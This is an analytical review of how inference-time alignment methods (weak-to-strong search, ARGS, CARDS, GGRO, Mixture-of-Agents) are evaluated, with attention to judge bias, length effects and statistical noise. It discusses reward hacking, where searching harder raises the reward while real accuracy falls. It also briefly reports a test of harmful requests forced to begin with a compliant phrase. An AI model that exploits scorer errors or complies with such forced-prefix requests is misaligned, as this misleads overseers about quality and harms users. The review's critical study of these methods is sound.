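The bias was close to zero for both base models when the two judges were GPT-4o and Llama. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended on how the judge was related to the data and how the students learned from that data.

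| Source of the training data | Method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | Tuning on its answers | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| A student of the judge, same prompts | Tuning on its answers | 17.8% | 20.7% |
| A model from the judge's series | Tuning on its answers | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| An older or newer series in the judge's family | Tuning on its answers | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| The judge itself | DPO on its preferences | 7.7% | 2.7% |
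| The judge itself | Four examples in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% |

(Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult questions, also scored by an LLM judge.)

Much of the bias seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. Since all three kinds of rewriting lowered the score, some of the drop may come from passing all the answers through one model, which would make them more alike.

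Weak-to-strong search is closest to the DPO case because the guides learned from GPT-4's ratings, not its answers. A leakage score of 2.7% would correspond to a shift of a little over 1 point, about a third of the headline gains. This estimate is rough because Li and colleagues tested tuned models and examples in prompts, not guided decoding. The large model writes every word, which might limit the influence of GPT-4's preferences, but the search picks the highest-scoring of up to 16 candidates at every step, which might amplify it.

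The original study also scored the answers with two reward models, UltraRM-13b and Starling-RM-34B, and the search improved both scores in all ten pairings. Neither reward model is an independent check, because UltraRM comes from the UltraFeedback project and Starling's developers also relied on AI feedback. Judgments from people or from a judge outside the GPT family would be more informative, as would tests with guides tuned on human preferences.

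Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show that controlling for length doesn't remove judges' bias toward their own model family. They had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge one another, and compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Judges favoured their own family by 6.7 points on average. The effect did not shrink after controlling for answer length and estimated quality, or after adding human verdicts on a subset of the pairs. Much of it was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge. The 6.7 points can't simply be subtracted from Zhou and colleagues' gains, because the study didn't include GPT-4 and because the judge in weak-to-strong search is related to the guide rather than to the model that writes the answer.

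Training experiments suggest that two weak models can provide a useful signal without GPT-4's ratings. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tuned stronger models on pairs of answers from Qwen models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, always treating the larger model's answer as the better one. For one 7B model, this worked as well as tuning on preference data that had required much stronger supervision. The gain from weak guides therefore need not all come from leakage, although this result is from tuning, not search.

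Asking a judge to be impartial is unlikely to remove its bias towards related models. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on human-labelled comparisons, such a prompt left this bias almost unchanged, at 18.3 compared with 17.8. Estimating the bias on similar comparisons and correcting for it reduced the figure to 7.3.

### Missing knowledge tests and later comparisons

Zhou and colleagues report no results on knowledge-based tasks. They leave open whether the search helps on tasks with checkable answers, and suggest trying it on reasoning and code. Their other experiments steer models towards writing positive film reviews and better summaries of Reddit posts. In both, the same reward model labelled the guide's preference data and scored the outputs, so the guide had learned to imitate the scorer.

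One summary produced by weak-to-strong search shows that a higher reward doesn't guarantee accuracy. The original post describes the writer's boyfriend as a physician in an intense fellowship programme. The summary calls him "very talented", which the post never says. It still received a reward of 3.04, compared with 1.77 for the summary from the large model alone and 1.85 for the one from the directly tuned model.

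Ding, Wang and colleagues (*W2S-AlignTree*, 2025) reran weak-to-strong search as a baseline for their method, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and its base version as the guide pair. They used it to steer eight models on open-ended requests and scored the answers with two reward models. The search beat the unguided model in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It won seven of the eight comparisons on models that had already been preference-tuned, but only four of the eight on the others.

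The results for base models look worse when compared with the guide's own score. Under one of the reward models, Llama-3-8B improved from −0.68 to −0.56 with guidance, while the 1B guide alone scored 0.64. The search can only choose from what the large model writes, so it can't help much when a base model rarely produces a good continuation. Ding and colleagues also didn't include a knowledge-based task, and they had an interest in their own method beating this baseline.

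A wider search doesn't always help either. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) used beam search with a token-level reward and found that scores on one dataset fell rapidly as the number of beams grew. Limiting the search with a threshold based on the model's uncertainty stabilised the results and made extra beams useful.

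## Reward-guided decoding: scored by its own reward and by a judge asked for detail

In reward-guided decoding, a reward model scores possible continuations as a language model writes, and the method favours those with high scores. The 2024 paper on ARGS, an early method of this kind, reported that it raised the average reward by 19.56% and won or tied 64.33% of comparisons with greedy decoding. But the first figure comes from the same reward model that steered the answers, and the second counts ties as successes and comes from GPT-4, which was instructed to reward detail. Results from other scorers and exam questions suggest that part of the improvement is real, though it varies a lot between models.

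### How a reward steers tokens and segments

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The model uses the same formula as Arena's ranking, so the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B), the difference in their rewards.

At each step, ARGS (short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) takes the k most probable next tokens, adds each one to the text so far and has the reward model score the result. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, choose the token v with the highest value of

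s(v) = LM(v) + w · r(text + v),

where LM(v) is the language model's own score for the token and w sets how much the reward counts. Suppose w is 1.5 and two tokens have probabilities of 61% and 22%, or −0.5 and −1.5 as logarithms. If their rewards are 2 and 3, the totals are 2.5 and 3.0, so ARGS picks the less probable token.

Cascade Reward Sampling, or CARDS, scores longer stretches of text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, let the model write until it becomes unsure of the next token, which they take as the end of a unit of meaning. The reward model then scores the whole text so far, and the method keeps the new segment with probability

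min(1, exp((r − τ)/β)).

If the method rejects a segment, the model writes another. The threshold τ rises as the answer gets longer, and β controls how readily the method accepts low rewards. With τ at 7.5 and β at 0.7, a segment that brings the reward to 6.8 has a 37% chance of being accepted.

CARDS is much faster than ARGS. In Li and colleagues' timing test with Llama-7B, CARDS took 76 minutes to generate 100 answers and ARGS took 239, calling the reward model 5,120 times per answer. The test didn't use a judge, so a judge's preferences about length and style can't have biased the result.

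### The guiding reward as a measure of success

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. They tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies, then trained a reward model on the pairs. The tuned model's answers had an average reward of 5.73 with greedy decoding and 6.87 with ARGS. The same reward model guided ARGS and scored the answers from both methods. Khanov and colleagues also chose w and k for the highest average reward on validation data.

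Scoring the method by its own reward is defensible because high reward is the stated objective, and measuring it checks whether the optimiser works. The method can fail this check, since average reward in the experiments fell when w was too large, perhaps because the best-scoring next token doesn't always lead to the best complete answer. Measuring reward also allows a fair comparison of two methods that search for the same reward with different amounts of computation.

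The defence doesn't cover the claim that the answers are better. The reward model's preference matched the human choice on 74.6% of validation pairs, so it was wrong on about a quarter of them, and a search for high rewards will also find answers that it scores too highly. The defence also doesn't cover comparisons with systems that had a different objective. On another dataset, ARGS had an average reward of 5.98, against 5.88 for PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and 5.65 for DPO. PPO was trained against the reward model used for scoring but DPO wasn't, so DPO's lower score doesn't show that its answers were worse.

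The 19.56% gain is also hard to interpret, because a reward has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every reward would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged but shrink the gain to about 7%. The difference of 1.14 is more meaningful. If it were the same on every prompt, the reward model would predict that people prefer the ARGS answer 76% of the time.

One experiment in the ARGS study comes closer to an independent check. Khanov and colleagues guided small OPT models with reward models of 125 million and 350 million parameters, and scored all the answers with the larger one. ARGS beat greedy decoding with either reward model. But both reward models were trained on the same dataset, so they may share many errors.

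CARDS also calculated its main reward scores with the reward model that guided its decoding. The researchers set its target reward slightly above ARGS's score to make sure that CARDS would beat the baselines on reward. For Llama-7B, ARGS scored 7.85, the target was 8.5, and CARDS reached 8.30.

### A separate reward model as the scorer

In an appendix, Li and colleagues swap the reward models, so that the one built for Mistral scores Llama's answers and the other way round. The table sets these scores beside those from the guiding reward model and GPT-4's ratings out of 10. (RAIN is a method in which the language model evaluates its own unfinished text.)

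| System | Llama: guiding reward | Llama: separate reward | Llama: GPT-4 | Mistral: guiding reward | Mistral: separate reward | Mistral: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 5.80 | 1.58 | 5.26 | 5.05 | 6.05 | 7.05 |
| PPO | 6.10 | 3.67 | 5.76 | 6.59 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| RAIN | 7.56 | 4.50 | 5.84 | 7.64 | 5.27 | 7.30 |
| ARGS | 7.85 | 2.94 | 5.82 | 8.85 | 2.05 | 7.57 |
| CARDS | 8.30 | 3.89 | 6.28 | 12.49 | 6.14 | 7.65 |

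For Llama, both guided methods, ARGS and CARDS, still show gains when scored by a separate reward, but they rank lower. ARGS scores above PPO and RAIN under the guiding reward and below both under the separate one. CARDS drops from first to second, behind RAIN.

For Mistral, CARDS gains 7.44 points under the reward model that guides it and 0.09 under a different one. ARGS gains 3.80 points under the first and loses 4.00 under the second. Li and colleagues warn that scores from a different reward model may not be informative, because reward models have slightly different preferences. That could explain a small discrepancy, but a 4-point loss implies that people would prefer the unguided answer 98% of the time. GPT-4 rated the ARGS answers above the unguided ones, so it isn't clear which scorer is right. GPT-4 also gave CARDS and ARGS similar scores, 7.65 and 7.57, while the guiding reward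 model's scores imply that people would prefer CARDS 97% of the time.

Whether guidance helps can depend on the reward model. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model guided Llama-7B, GPT-4 rated the ARGS answers 3.49 and the CARDS answers 5.48. Li and colleagues present this as a success for CARDS over ARGS. But the unguided model had scored 5.26 in the main experiment, so CARDS barely improved on it and ARGS made its answers much worse. Claude 3, the second judge, rated both below the unguided model.

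ARGS may be less reliable because it needs a reward for every unfinished answer. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that training a reward model only on complete answers does not constrain its scores for unfinished ones. In their extreme example, the model gives every unfinished answer a reward of zero and scores the complete answer correctly at the last token. This model would rank complete answers perfectly but give ARGS no guidance until that token.

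The theorem covers what a reward model could learn from its training rather than what it typically learns, and the higher rewards that ARGS achieves suggest that partial scores do carry some information. But in Rashid and colleagues' experiments, ARGS-style guidance did worse than PPO and DPO, reversing the ranking in the ARGS study. They get better results by training the reward model on the beginnings of answers, treating the beginning of a preferred answer as preferred too. CARDS keeps the ordinary reward model but uses it only at the end of a segment, where Li and colleagues found its scores nearly as accurate as on complete answers.

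### A judge with instructions to reward detail

Khanov and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare answers to 300 prompts. They describe its criteria as helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy and insightfulness, but in the prompt they publish, they tell GPT-4 to rate "the harmlessness, helpfulness, and level of detail" of the two answers. They then mention level of detail again, along with depth, in a longer list of factors.

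The judge was asked for detail, and detailed answers are usually longer, so a judge that gave extra credit for length would partly be following its instructions, unlike in the earlier experiments on length bias. The study doesn't report answer lengths, so readers can't correct the win rate for length.

The sample answers show that a longer answer can be better. In one example, a user says twice that they want advice for job interviews. With greedy decoding, the model replies, "What kind of work would you like to do?", which the user has already answered. With ARGS, it gives about 90 words of sensible advice on practice, clothes and documents. In another example, the user asks about winter gloves. With greedy decoding, the model says it doesn't understand the question. With ARGS, it recommends leather gloves, then starts seven sentences in a row with "They are also" and calls the gloves durable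 three times. A judge should prefer the ARGS answer in both cases, but in the second it may also give credit for the padding.

CARDS uses the same comparison prompt. Its prompt for rating single answers also asks for detail, and instructs the judge not to mark an answer down for being cut off by the 128-token limit, so an answer can ramble to the limit without losing marks for being unfinished. Li and colleagues found that longer answers also tended to receive higher rewards from the reward model, so the reward model and the judge could favour the same long answers.

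Li and colleagues also measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. CARDS raised Mistral's win rate from 5.9% to 6.8% and Llama's from 0.8% to 1.6%. ARGS left Mistral at 5.9% and lowered Llama to 0.5%. With 805 prompts, all of these changes are within the noise. The scores are also very low, probably in part because of the 128-token limit, so the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

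### Counting ties as successes

ARGS and CARDS both report a win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons that the method didn't lose. If a system wins 30% of comparisons, ties 40% and loses 30%, it and its opponent both have a win-or-tie rate of 70%. Counting each tie as half a win gives both 50%, which correctly shows that they performed equally well.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports wins, ties and losses separately, so both rates can be calculated. Its method, GGRO, resembles nudging, but the inserted word comes from the reward model. When the language model's prediction of the next word is uncertain, GGRO estimates which word would raise the reward most, has the model continue from it, and keeps the best-scoring of up to eight versions of the segment. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared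 GGRO's answers with those of other methods on 150 HH-RLHF prompts.

| GGRO against | Win | Tie | Loss | Win-or-tie rate | Ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 57.3 | 12.7 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 63.7 |
| ARGS | 52.0 | 12.0 | 36.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 |
| Rejection sampling | 45.3 | 14.0 | 40.7 | 59.3 | 52.3 |
| Best-of-64 | 45.3 | 10.0 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 50.3 |

Against best-of-64, GGRO won 68 comparisons and lost 67. A win-or-tie rate of 55.3% would make that look like a clear lead.

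The ARGS study doesn't separate wins from ties. ARGS probably does have an advantage over greedy decoding, since it lost 35.7% of those comparisons and so won more than it lost unless ties exceeded 28.7%. Against top-k sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable few, it won or tied only 54.3% of the time, so it won more than it lost only if ties were below 8.7%. If ties made up 12% of the verdicts, as they did between GGRO and ARGS, counting each tie as half a win would give ARGS 58.3% against greedy decoding and 48.3% against top-k sampling.

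The CARDS abstract claims win-or-tie rates of over 90%. For Llama, with GPT-4 as judge, the rate is 99% against the unguided model but 79% against DPO and 64% against PPO.

### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

A reward model's errors matter more as a search considers more candidates. Suppose the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of 16 answers will have a reward about 2.5 above average but a true quality only 1.25 above average, because half of the apparent gain is error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

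In this example, answer quality still improves with more candidates, but only half as fast as the reward. Quality starts to fall only if the very highest rewards tend to go to worse answers. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N and similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as the search gets stronger. They call it reward hacking when quality first rises and then falls. Their abstract describes that pattern as inevitable, but the theorem also allows quality to keep rising. The theorem covers selection among complete answers, so it doesn't directly apply to ARGS or CARDS.

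Lin and Zhang observed the pattern on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. As they increased the number of answers in best-of-N from 2 to 48, the average reward kept rising, but accuracy rose and then fell. Judged by reward alone, the whole range would have looked like an improvement. GGRO's accuracy kept rising with more computation, though they tested it with at most eight versions of each segment.

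### Separate scorers and knowledge-based tasks in 2026

*Alignment-Aware Decoding*, published in 2026, guides decoding with a log-probability ratio like the one in weak-to-strong search, but scores the answers with a separate measure that it calls an oracle reward. The method's win rate against greedy decoding from the same preference-tuned model was 78 to 86% on one dataset and 60 to 63% on HH-RLHF. It also beat emulated fine-tuning, the family in which the paper places GenARM, another method based on token-level rewards. But the main results cover six preference datasets and no knowledge-based task, and they don't include answer lengths. The paper's sample answer to a question about the smallest breed of dog gives the Chihuahua's height, weight and head size as well as its name, and a reward model might score it highly for that detail.

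GGRO has a broader evaluation. Lin and Zhang still use the judge prompt that asks for detail, and they report neither answer lengths nor scores from a second reward model. However, their safety results come from a separate classifier. On harmful requests where the answer has to begin "Sure, I can help with that", the share of unsafe answers fell from 54.0% to 26.2% with GGRO and to 34.3% with best-of-64. They also tested two multiple-choice exams, with these accuracies for a larger and a smaller Llama model:

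| System | ARC-Challenge, 8B | MMLU-Pro, 8B | ARC-Challenge, 3B | MMLU-Pro, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 84.0 | 44.1 | 80.0 | 39.5 |
| ARGS | 92.0 | 51.4 | 84.0 | 37.3 |
| CARDS | 91.8 | 50.3 | 82.8 | 40.1 |
| Best-of-64 | 92.8 | 52.5 | 86.0 | 44.2 |
| GGRO | 94.3 | 54.0 | 86.0 | 44.6 |

With the 8B model, all four guided methods in the table gain at least 6 points on both exams. Tone and format are unlikely to explain much of the gain, because the unguided model had already been tuned to follow instructions and every system received the same request to reason step by step and give a final answer in a set format. These gains are better evidence for reward guidance than any of the average rewards. With the 3B model and its weaker reward model, ARGS scores 2 points below the unguided model on MMLU-Pro, and CARDS matches it.

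GGRO's lead over best-of-64 is at most 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance, because Lin and Zhang used only 100 questions from ARC-Challenge and 210 from MMLU-Pro. The margins they report cover only variation between four runs. The choice of questions alone gives each MMLU-Pro score a standard error of about 3.4 points.

The results also don't show how much of the gain requires a reward model. Lin and Zhang don't report how often the most common of the 64 answers was correct, so the language model might have achieved much of the improvement by itself.

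## Mixture-of-Agents: combined models against repeated samples of one model

In Mixture-of-Agents, or MoA, several models each answer the prompt, then an aggregator model writes a new answer based on theirs. In 2024, a mixture of six open models had a length-controlled win rate of 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. But the aggregator did at least as well when all six answers came from the best of those models. Much of the gain credited to mixing models therefore comes from sampling more answers and rewriting them.

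### How the layers work

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, call the models that supply answers "proposers". Their default system has three layers. In the first layer, six open models answer independently: WizardLM-8x22B, two sizes of Qwen1.5, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Mixtral-8x22B and dbrx-instruct. In the second, each of the six reads all the answers and writes a new one. In the third, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat reads the six new answers and writes the final one. This takes 13 generations per prompt, while a two-layer version that goes straight from the first six answers to the final one takes seven.

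The models exchange only text, so they can come from any developer. The main practical drawback is delay, because the user sees nothing until the last layer starts generating text.

The aggregator's prompt includes a warning that some of the answers may be wrong and an instruction to give a "refined, accurate, and comprehensive reply" that is well structured. Some of the gain may come from this instruction, since judges tend to reward comprehensive, well-structured answers.

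In one example, a user wants to talk about the song "Smooth". Llama's answer describes it as a collaboration between Rob Thomas and Santana, and WizardLM's answer includes its 12 weeks at the top of the American chart. The aggregated answer includes both facts, but the judge gave it and WizardLM's answer the same 99% chance of being better than the reference. For a question about how to become an author, however, the best single answer scored 16% and the aggregated one 33%, so the aggregator can sometimes improve on every answer it combines.

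### The AlpacaEval result and answer length

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) add Arena-Hard results to the conference version of the paper and report them as a plain win rate. MoA-Lite is a cheaper two-layer variant of MoA that uses the smaller Qwen model as aggregator.

| System | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoA with GPT-4o as final aggregator | 78.7 | 65.7 | 90.3 |
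| MoA, open models only | 59.8 | 65.1 | 77.4 |
| MoA-Lite | 57.0 | 59.3 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.3 | 57.5 | 79.2 |
| WizardLM alone | 62.3 | 51.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen1.5-110B alone | 33.8 | 43.9 | 56.4 |

The open mixture's 7.6-point lead over GPT-4o is about three times the standard error. The lead is slightly larger before adjusting for answer length, so length doesn't explain it. But on Arena-Hard the same mixture scores 1.8 points below GPT-4o. That difference could be due to chance, but the 2024 claim that a mixture of open models surpassed GPT-4o holds on some benchmarks and not others.

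The comparison with WizardLM, the best single component, depends on length control. The mixture leads WizardLM by 13.8 points on the length-controlled score but trails it by 2.5 on the raw score. WizardLM loses 11 points under length control, which suggests that its answers are much longer than the reference's. The mixture also leads by 6 points on Arena-Hard without any correction, which supports the length-controlled result.

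Length matters even more when GPT-4o is the final aggregator. The raw win rate is 27.4 points higher than for GPT-4o alone, but the length-controlled win rate is only 8.2 points higher. GPT-4o probably wrote much longer answers when it had six others to draw on.

The 2024 preprint doesn't report average answer lengths, but the mixture did poorly on conciseness on FLASK, a benchmark that scores twelve skills separately. Wang and colleagues call its answers "marginally more verbose" in the preprint and "moderately more verbose" in the conference version. The preprint lists seven skills on which the mixture improved over its aggregator. The conference version keeps only robustness, correctness and insightfulness, dropping factuality and completeness among others.

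### Six answers from the best model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the mixture needs different models. They kept the two-layer design, with Qwen1.5-110B as aggregator, but replaced the six proposer models with six samples from WizardLM. This version, which they call Self-MoA, had a length-controlled win rate of 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1% for the six-model mixture.

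Wang and colleagues had already run nearly the same comparison. In their results, six WizardLM answers score 63.8% and the six-model mixture scores 61.3%. Repeating WizardLM therefore leads by 2.5 points in their study and 6.6 in the other. If the scores came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points, so chance could explain the smaller lead but probably not the larger one. Neither study shows a benefit from replacing WizardLM's extra samples with other models' answers.

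Wang and colleagues concluded that different models work better than repeated samples of one, because their mixture scored 61.3% and the single-model version 56.7%. Li and colleagues note that the original study doesn't name the single model and suspect that it was a weak one. It was almost certainly Qwen1.5-110B, because the same score appears elsewhere in the results for six Qwen answers. Qwen alone scores 7 points below WizardLM, so the comparison shows only that a mixture containing WizardLM beats repeated samples of a weaker model.

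Despite its name, Self-MoA in this experiment still uses two models, because WizardLM supplies the answers and Qwen writes the final one. Li and colleagues also tested single-model versions, in which each of two preference-tuned Gemma models with 9 billion parameters combined four of its own answers. One model's score rose from 76.7% to 78.5% and the other's from 72.4% to 75.0%. These gains are much smaller, and either could be due to chance. The starting scores also give reason to doubt the benchmark, since a 9B model scored 19 points above GPT-4o.

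### Separating samples, rewriting and mixing

With the results of Wang and colleagues, we can see the effect of adding one component at a time. Every row below uses Qwen1.5-110B for the final answer, and the scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Step | Win rate before | Win rate after | Change | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen rewrites one of its own answers | 43.9 | 47.8 | +3.9 | Rewriting |
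| Qwen reads six of its own answers | 47.8 | 56.7 | +8.9 | Extra samples |
| Six different models replace the six Qwen samples | 56.7 | 61.3 | +4.6 | Different models, including a stronger one |
| Six WizardLM samples replace the mixture | 61.3 | 63.8 | +2.5 | The best model repeated, instead of mixed |

The mixture gains 17.4 points over Qwen alone, and Qwen achieves 12.8 of them (74%) without any other model. The remaining 4.6 points could come from different knowledge in the six models, or just from access to WizardLM's better answers. The last row supports the second explanation, because giving Qwen only WizardLM's answers works at least as well as using all six models.

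In a different comparison, Li and colleagues had the aggregator either write a new answer or return the most consistent of the six answers.

| Source of the six answers | Most consistent answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Six different models | 53.8 | 59.1 |
| WizardLM, sampled six times | 60.2 | 65.7 |

WizardLM alone scores 53.1% in this study. Sampling it six times and having Qwen choose the best answer adds 7.1 points, and having Qwen write a new answer instead of choosing one adds another 5.5. When Qwen chooses from the mixture's answers, the score is barely higher than for a single WizardLM answer. Having Qwen write a new answer from the mixture adds 5.3 points.

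The size of each step depends on the order in which the ingredients are added, so the shares are approximate. They also don't show why rewriting helps. The new answer could combine facts from several candidates, or it could just be more polished, and length control wouldn't remove credit for better formatting. Including several answers also lengthens the prompt, whatever they contain. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026) controls for this by comparing a direct answer with answers based on one candidate, duplicates of a candidate, or several different candidates. An aggregator that improved as much with duplicates as with different candidates would not be benefiting from diversity.

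Wang and colleagues call models "collaborative" because they score higher after reading other models' answers, even when those answers are worse than their own. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 34.4% alone to 45.0% when it aggregated six answers. But one of the six came from WizardLM, which scores 51.3% alone. Mixtral and dbrx-instruct also stayed below that score as aggregators, and WizardLM reached only 52.9% when it aggregated the same six answers. The weaker models may therefore have improved mainly by drawing, imperfectly, on a better model's answers.

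### Tests with checkable answers

Wang and colleagues report one test of mathematical reasoning, on the competition problems in MATH. With Qwen1.5-110B as aggregator, accuracy rose from 50.0% for Qwen alone to 57.6% after three layers. That is 3.2 points above the best single component, again WizardLM, which scored 54.4%. All the published scores are multiples of 0.2 points, which fits a sample of 500 problems, and at that size a 3.2-point gain could be chance. The improvement looks much larger for weak aggregators, such as Mixtral, which rose from 28.2% to 55.6%, but there the system only catches up with models already in the mixture. The preprint doesn't include a vote among the six models' answers, which would have been a useful comparison.

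Li and colleagues ran a broader test with three specialised models: Qwen2-7B-Instruct for general knowledge, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite-Instruct for code and Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct for mathematics. They tested them on 3,000 MMLU questions whose errors had been corrected, the 5,000 test problems in MATH, and CRUX, which asks a model to predict the inputs or outputs of 800 short Python functions. They compared 13 mixtures of six answers each, all with Qwen2-7B-Instruct as the aggregator.

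| System | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for the test | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures for the test | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six answers from the best model, same aggregator | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Repeated answers from the best model, which also aggregates | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

On CRUX and MATH, every mixture scores below the best single model answering once. Only on MMLU does mixing beat the best component, and six answers from that component do just as well. (For the 69.8% on MATH, the model aggregated only three answers, because it can't read a longer prompt.)

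Li and colleagues report that Self-MoA beats mixing by an average of 3.8 points on these tests. This overstates the advantage because Self-MoA uses a different model for each test, while the mixture is fixed. If the mixture can also change and the aggregator stays the same, the average lead falls to 1.6 points. In that comparison, the leads of 0.1 points on MMLU and 0.8 on MATH are within the noise, and even the 3.8-point lead on CRUX could be chance if the samples were separate.

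Repeatedly sampling the best model on each test and aggregating its answers adds 2.9 points on MMLU, 3.1 on CRUX and 0.2 on MATH. WizardLM gained 12.6 points on AlpacaEval. The contrast is only suggestive because the models and aggregators differ, but one would expect it if much of the AlpacaEval gain came from fuller and better-organised answers.

The gain on MATH is larger when the proposer is not the specialist. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2-7B-Instruct each score 53.8% alone, but the score is 63.1% when Qwen aggregates six DeepSeek answers. Tone can't explain a 9-point rise in accuracy. Li and colleagues don't report a majority vote on this test, so we don't know whether the aggregator did better than picking the most common answer would have.

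### Quality against diversity

To find out why repeating one model worked, Li and colleagues measured the quality and diversity of about 70 sets of proposers on each test. They varied the models and the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. They defined quality as the average accuracy of the six proposers and measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of different answers in a set. For six answers, the score ranges from 1 if all are identical to 6 if they have nothing in common.

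They then fitted the regression

t = αq + βd + γ,

where t is the accuracy of the combined system, q is quality and d is diversity. Both q and d are in standard deviations, so the coefficients can be compared.

| Test | Effect of quality (α) | Effect of diversity (β) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 |

On CRUX, raising the proposers' average quality by one standard deviation adds 4.5 points, and raising diversity by the same amount adds 1.4. Diversity helps on all three tests when quality stays the same. But adding a different model usually means adding a worse one. If a change of proposers raises diversity by one standard deviation but lowers quality by half a standard deviation, the regression predicts a loss of about 0.9 points on CRUX and a gain of about 0.5 on MATH.

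The ratio of the coefficients could change if Li and colleagues had chosen different sets of models and temperatures. The 70 sets are all combinations of the same three models, so they aren't independent, and the very small p-values exaggerate the certainty. Temperature also affects diversity, so β doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing models.

The studies disagree about whether the proposers or the aggregator matter more. On AlpacaEval, Wang and colleagues found that the system's score rose by 0.59 points for each extra point in the aggregator's own score, but by only 0.28 points for each extra point in the proposer's, based on six models in each role. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), which measures accuracy, reports that strong proposers can make up for a small aggregator, but a strong aggregator can't repair weak proposals. The results may differ because the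 aggregator determines the final answer's style, which affects a judge's score more than it affects accuracy.

*When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that the original study and Li and colleagues reached opposite conclusions because neither varied the aggregation method, and that diversity helps only when the aggregator is good enough at recognising the better answer. That is plausible, but both studies did vary the method to some extent. Wang and colleagues tried six aggregators as well as simple selection. When Li and colleagues tested selection, repeating WizardLM led by 6.4 points, almost the same lead as with rewriting.

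### When mixing helped

Mixing should work best when the models have different strengths and similar overall quality. Li and colleagues created such a case by pooling MMLU, CRUX and MATH in equal parts, without telling the system which test a question came from. Combining three answers from the mathematics model with three from the coding model gave an average score of 60.0%, against 59.7% for six answers from the coding model, the best of the three models overall. The lead grows to 0.7 points if the average gives less weight to tests on which scores vary widely. In practice, a router could probably tell a mathematics problem from a Python function and send each to the right specialist. With perfect routing and the same aggregator, Self-MoA scores 62.7%.

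Mixing models of similar quality also helped on MMLU. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct score 66.4% and 66.2% alone. With Qwen as aggregator, six Llama answers reach 71.3%, three from each model 70.7%, and six Qwen answers 69.0%. The mixture doesn't beat six Llama answers, but it gets most of the benefit without having to choose which model to repeat, which would be hard to predict from the individual scores alone.

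In another experiment, Li and colleagues aggregated 30 Qwen answers and then added a second model. Adding Llama, which is about as good as Qwen on MMLU, raised accuracy by around 2 points. Adding DeepSeek-Coder, which is 5 points worse, lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

Some later results are more favourable to mixing. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compares a mixture with the best single model at the same number of agents, which controls for extra samples. With eight agents, the mixture led by 14.3 points on a formal-logic test, the largest of several leads on that test. This is the strongest result for mixing among the studies here. If the test is the formal-logic part of MMLU, which has 126 questions, the lead is 18 questions.

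*Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports that a combination of three small models beat each of its members on a mathematics competition and a coding benchmark. No single member was best at both. The paper's headline improvements of 48% and 75% are relative to the average member, so they overstate the gain over the best one.

*PACE* (2026) shows how much that choice of baseline can matter. It re-examines a study by Zhang and colleagues in which models debate an answer and each call goes at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. In all four debate systems, the mixed version beat the average of the two single-model versions, but it beat the better of the two in three systems and lost to it in one. The published comparison's baseline without debate was a single greedy answer, so it doesn't show whether debate beats several samples at the same cost.

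### Comparisons at equal cost

In Li and colleagues' comparison, two-layer Self-MoA scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval with seven generations, while the three-layer mixture scored 65.4% with 13. The scores are effectively tied, so repeating one model cut the number of generations by almost half, though the cost may not have fallen by the same proportion.

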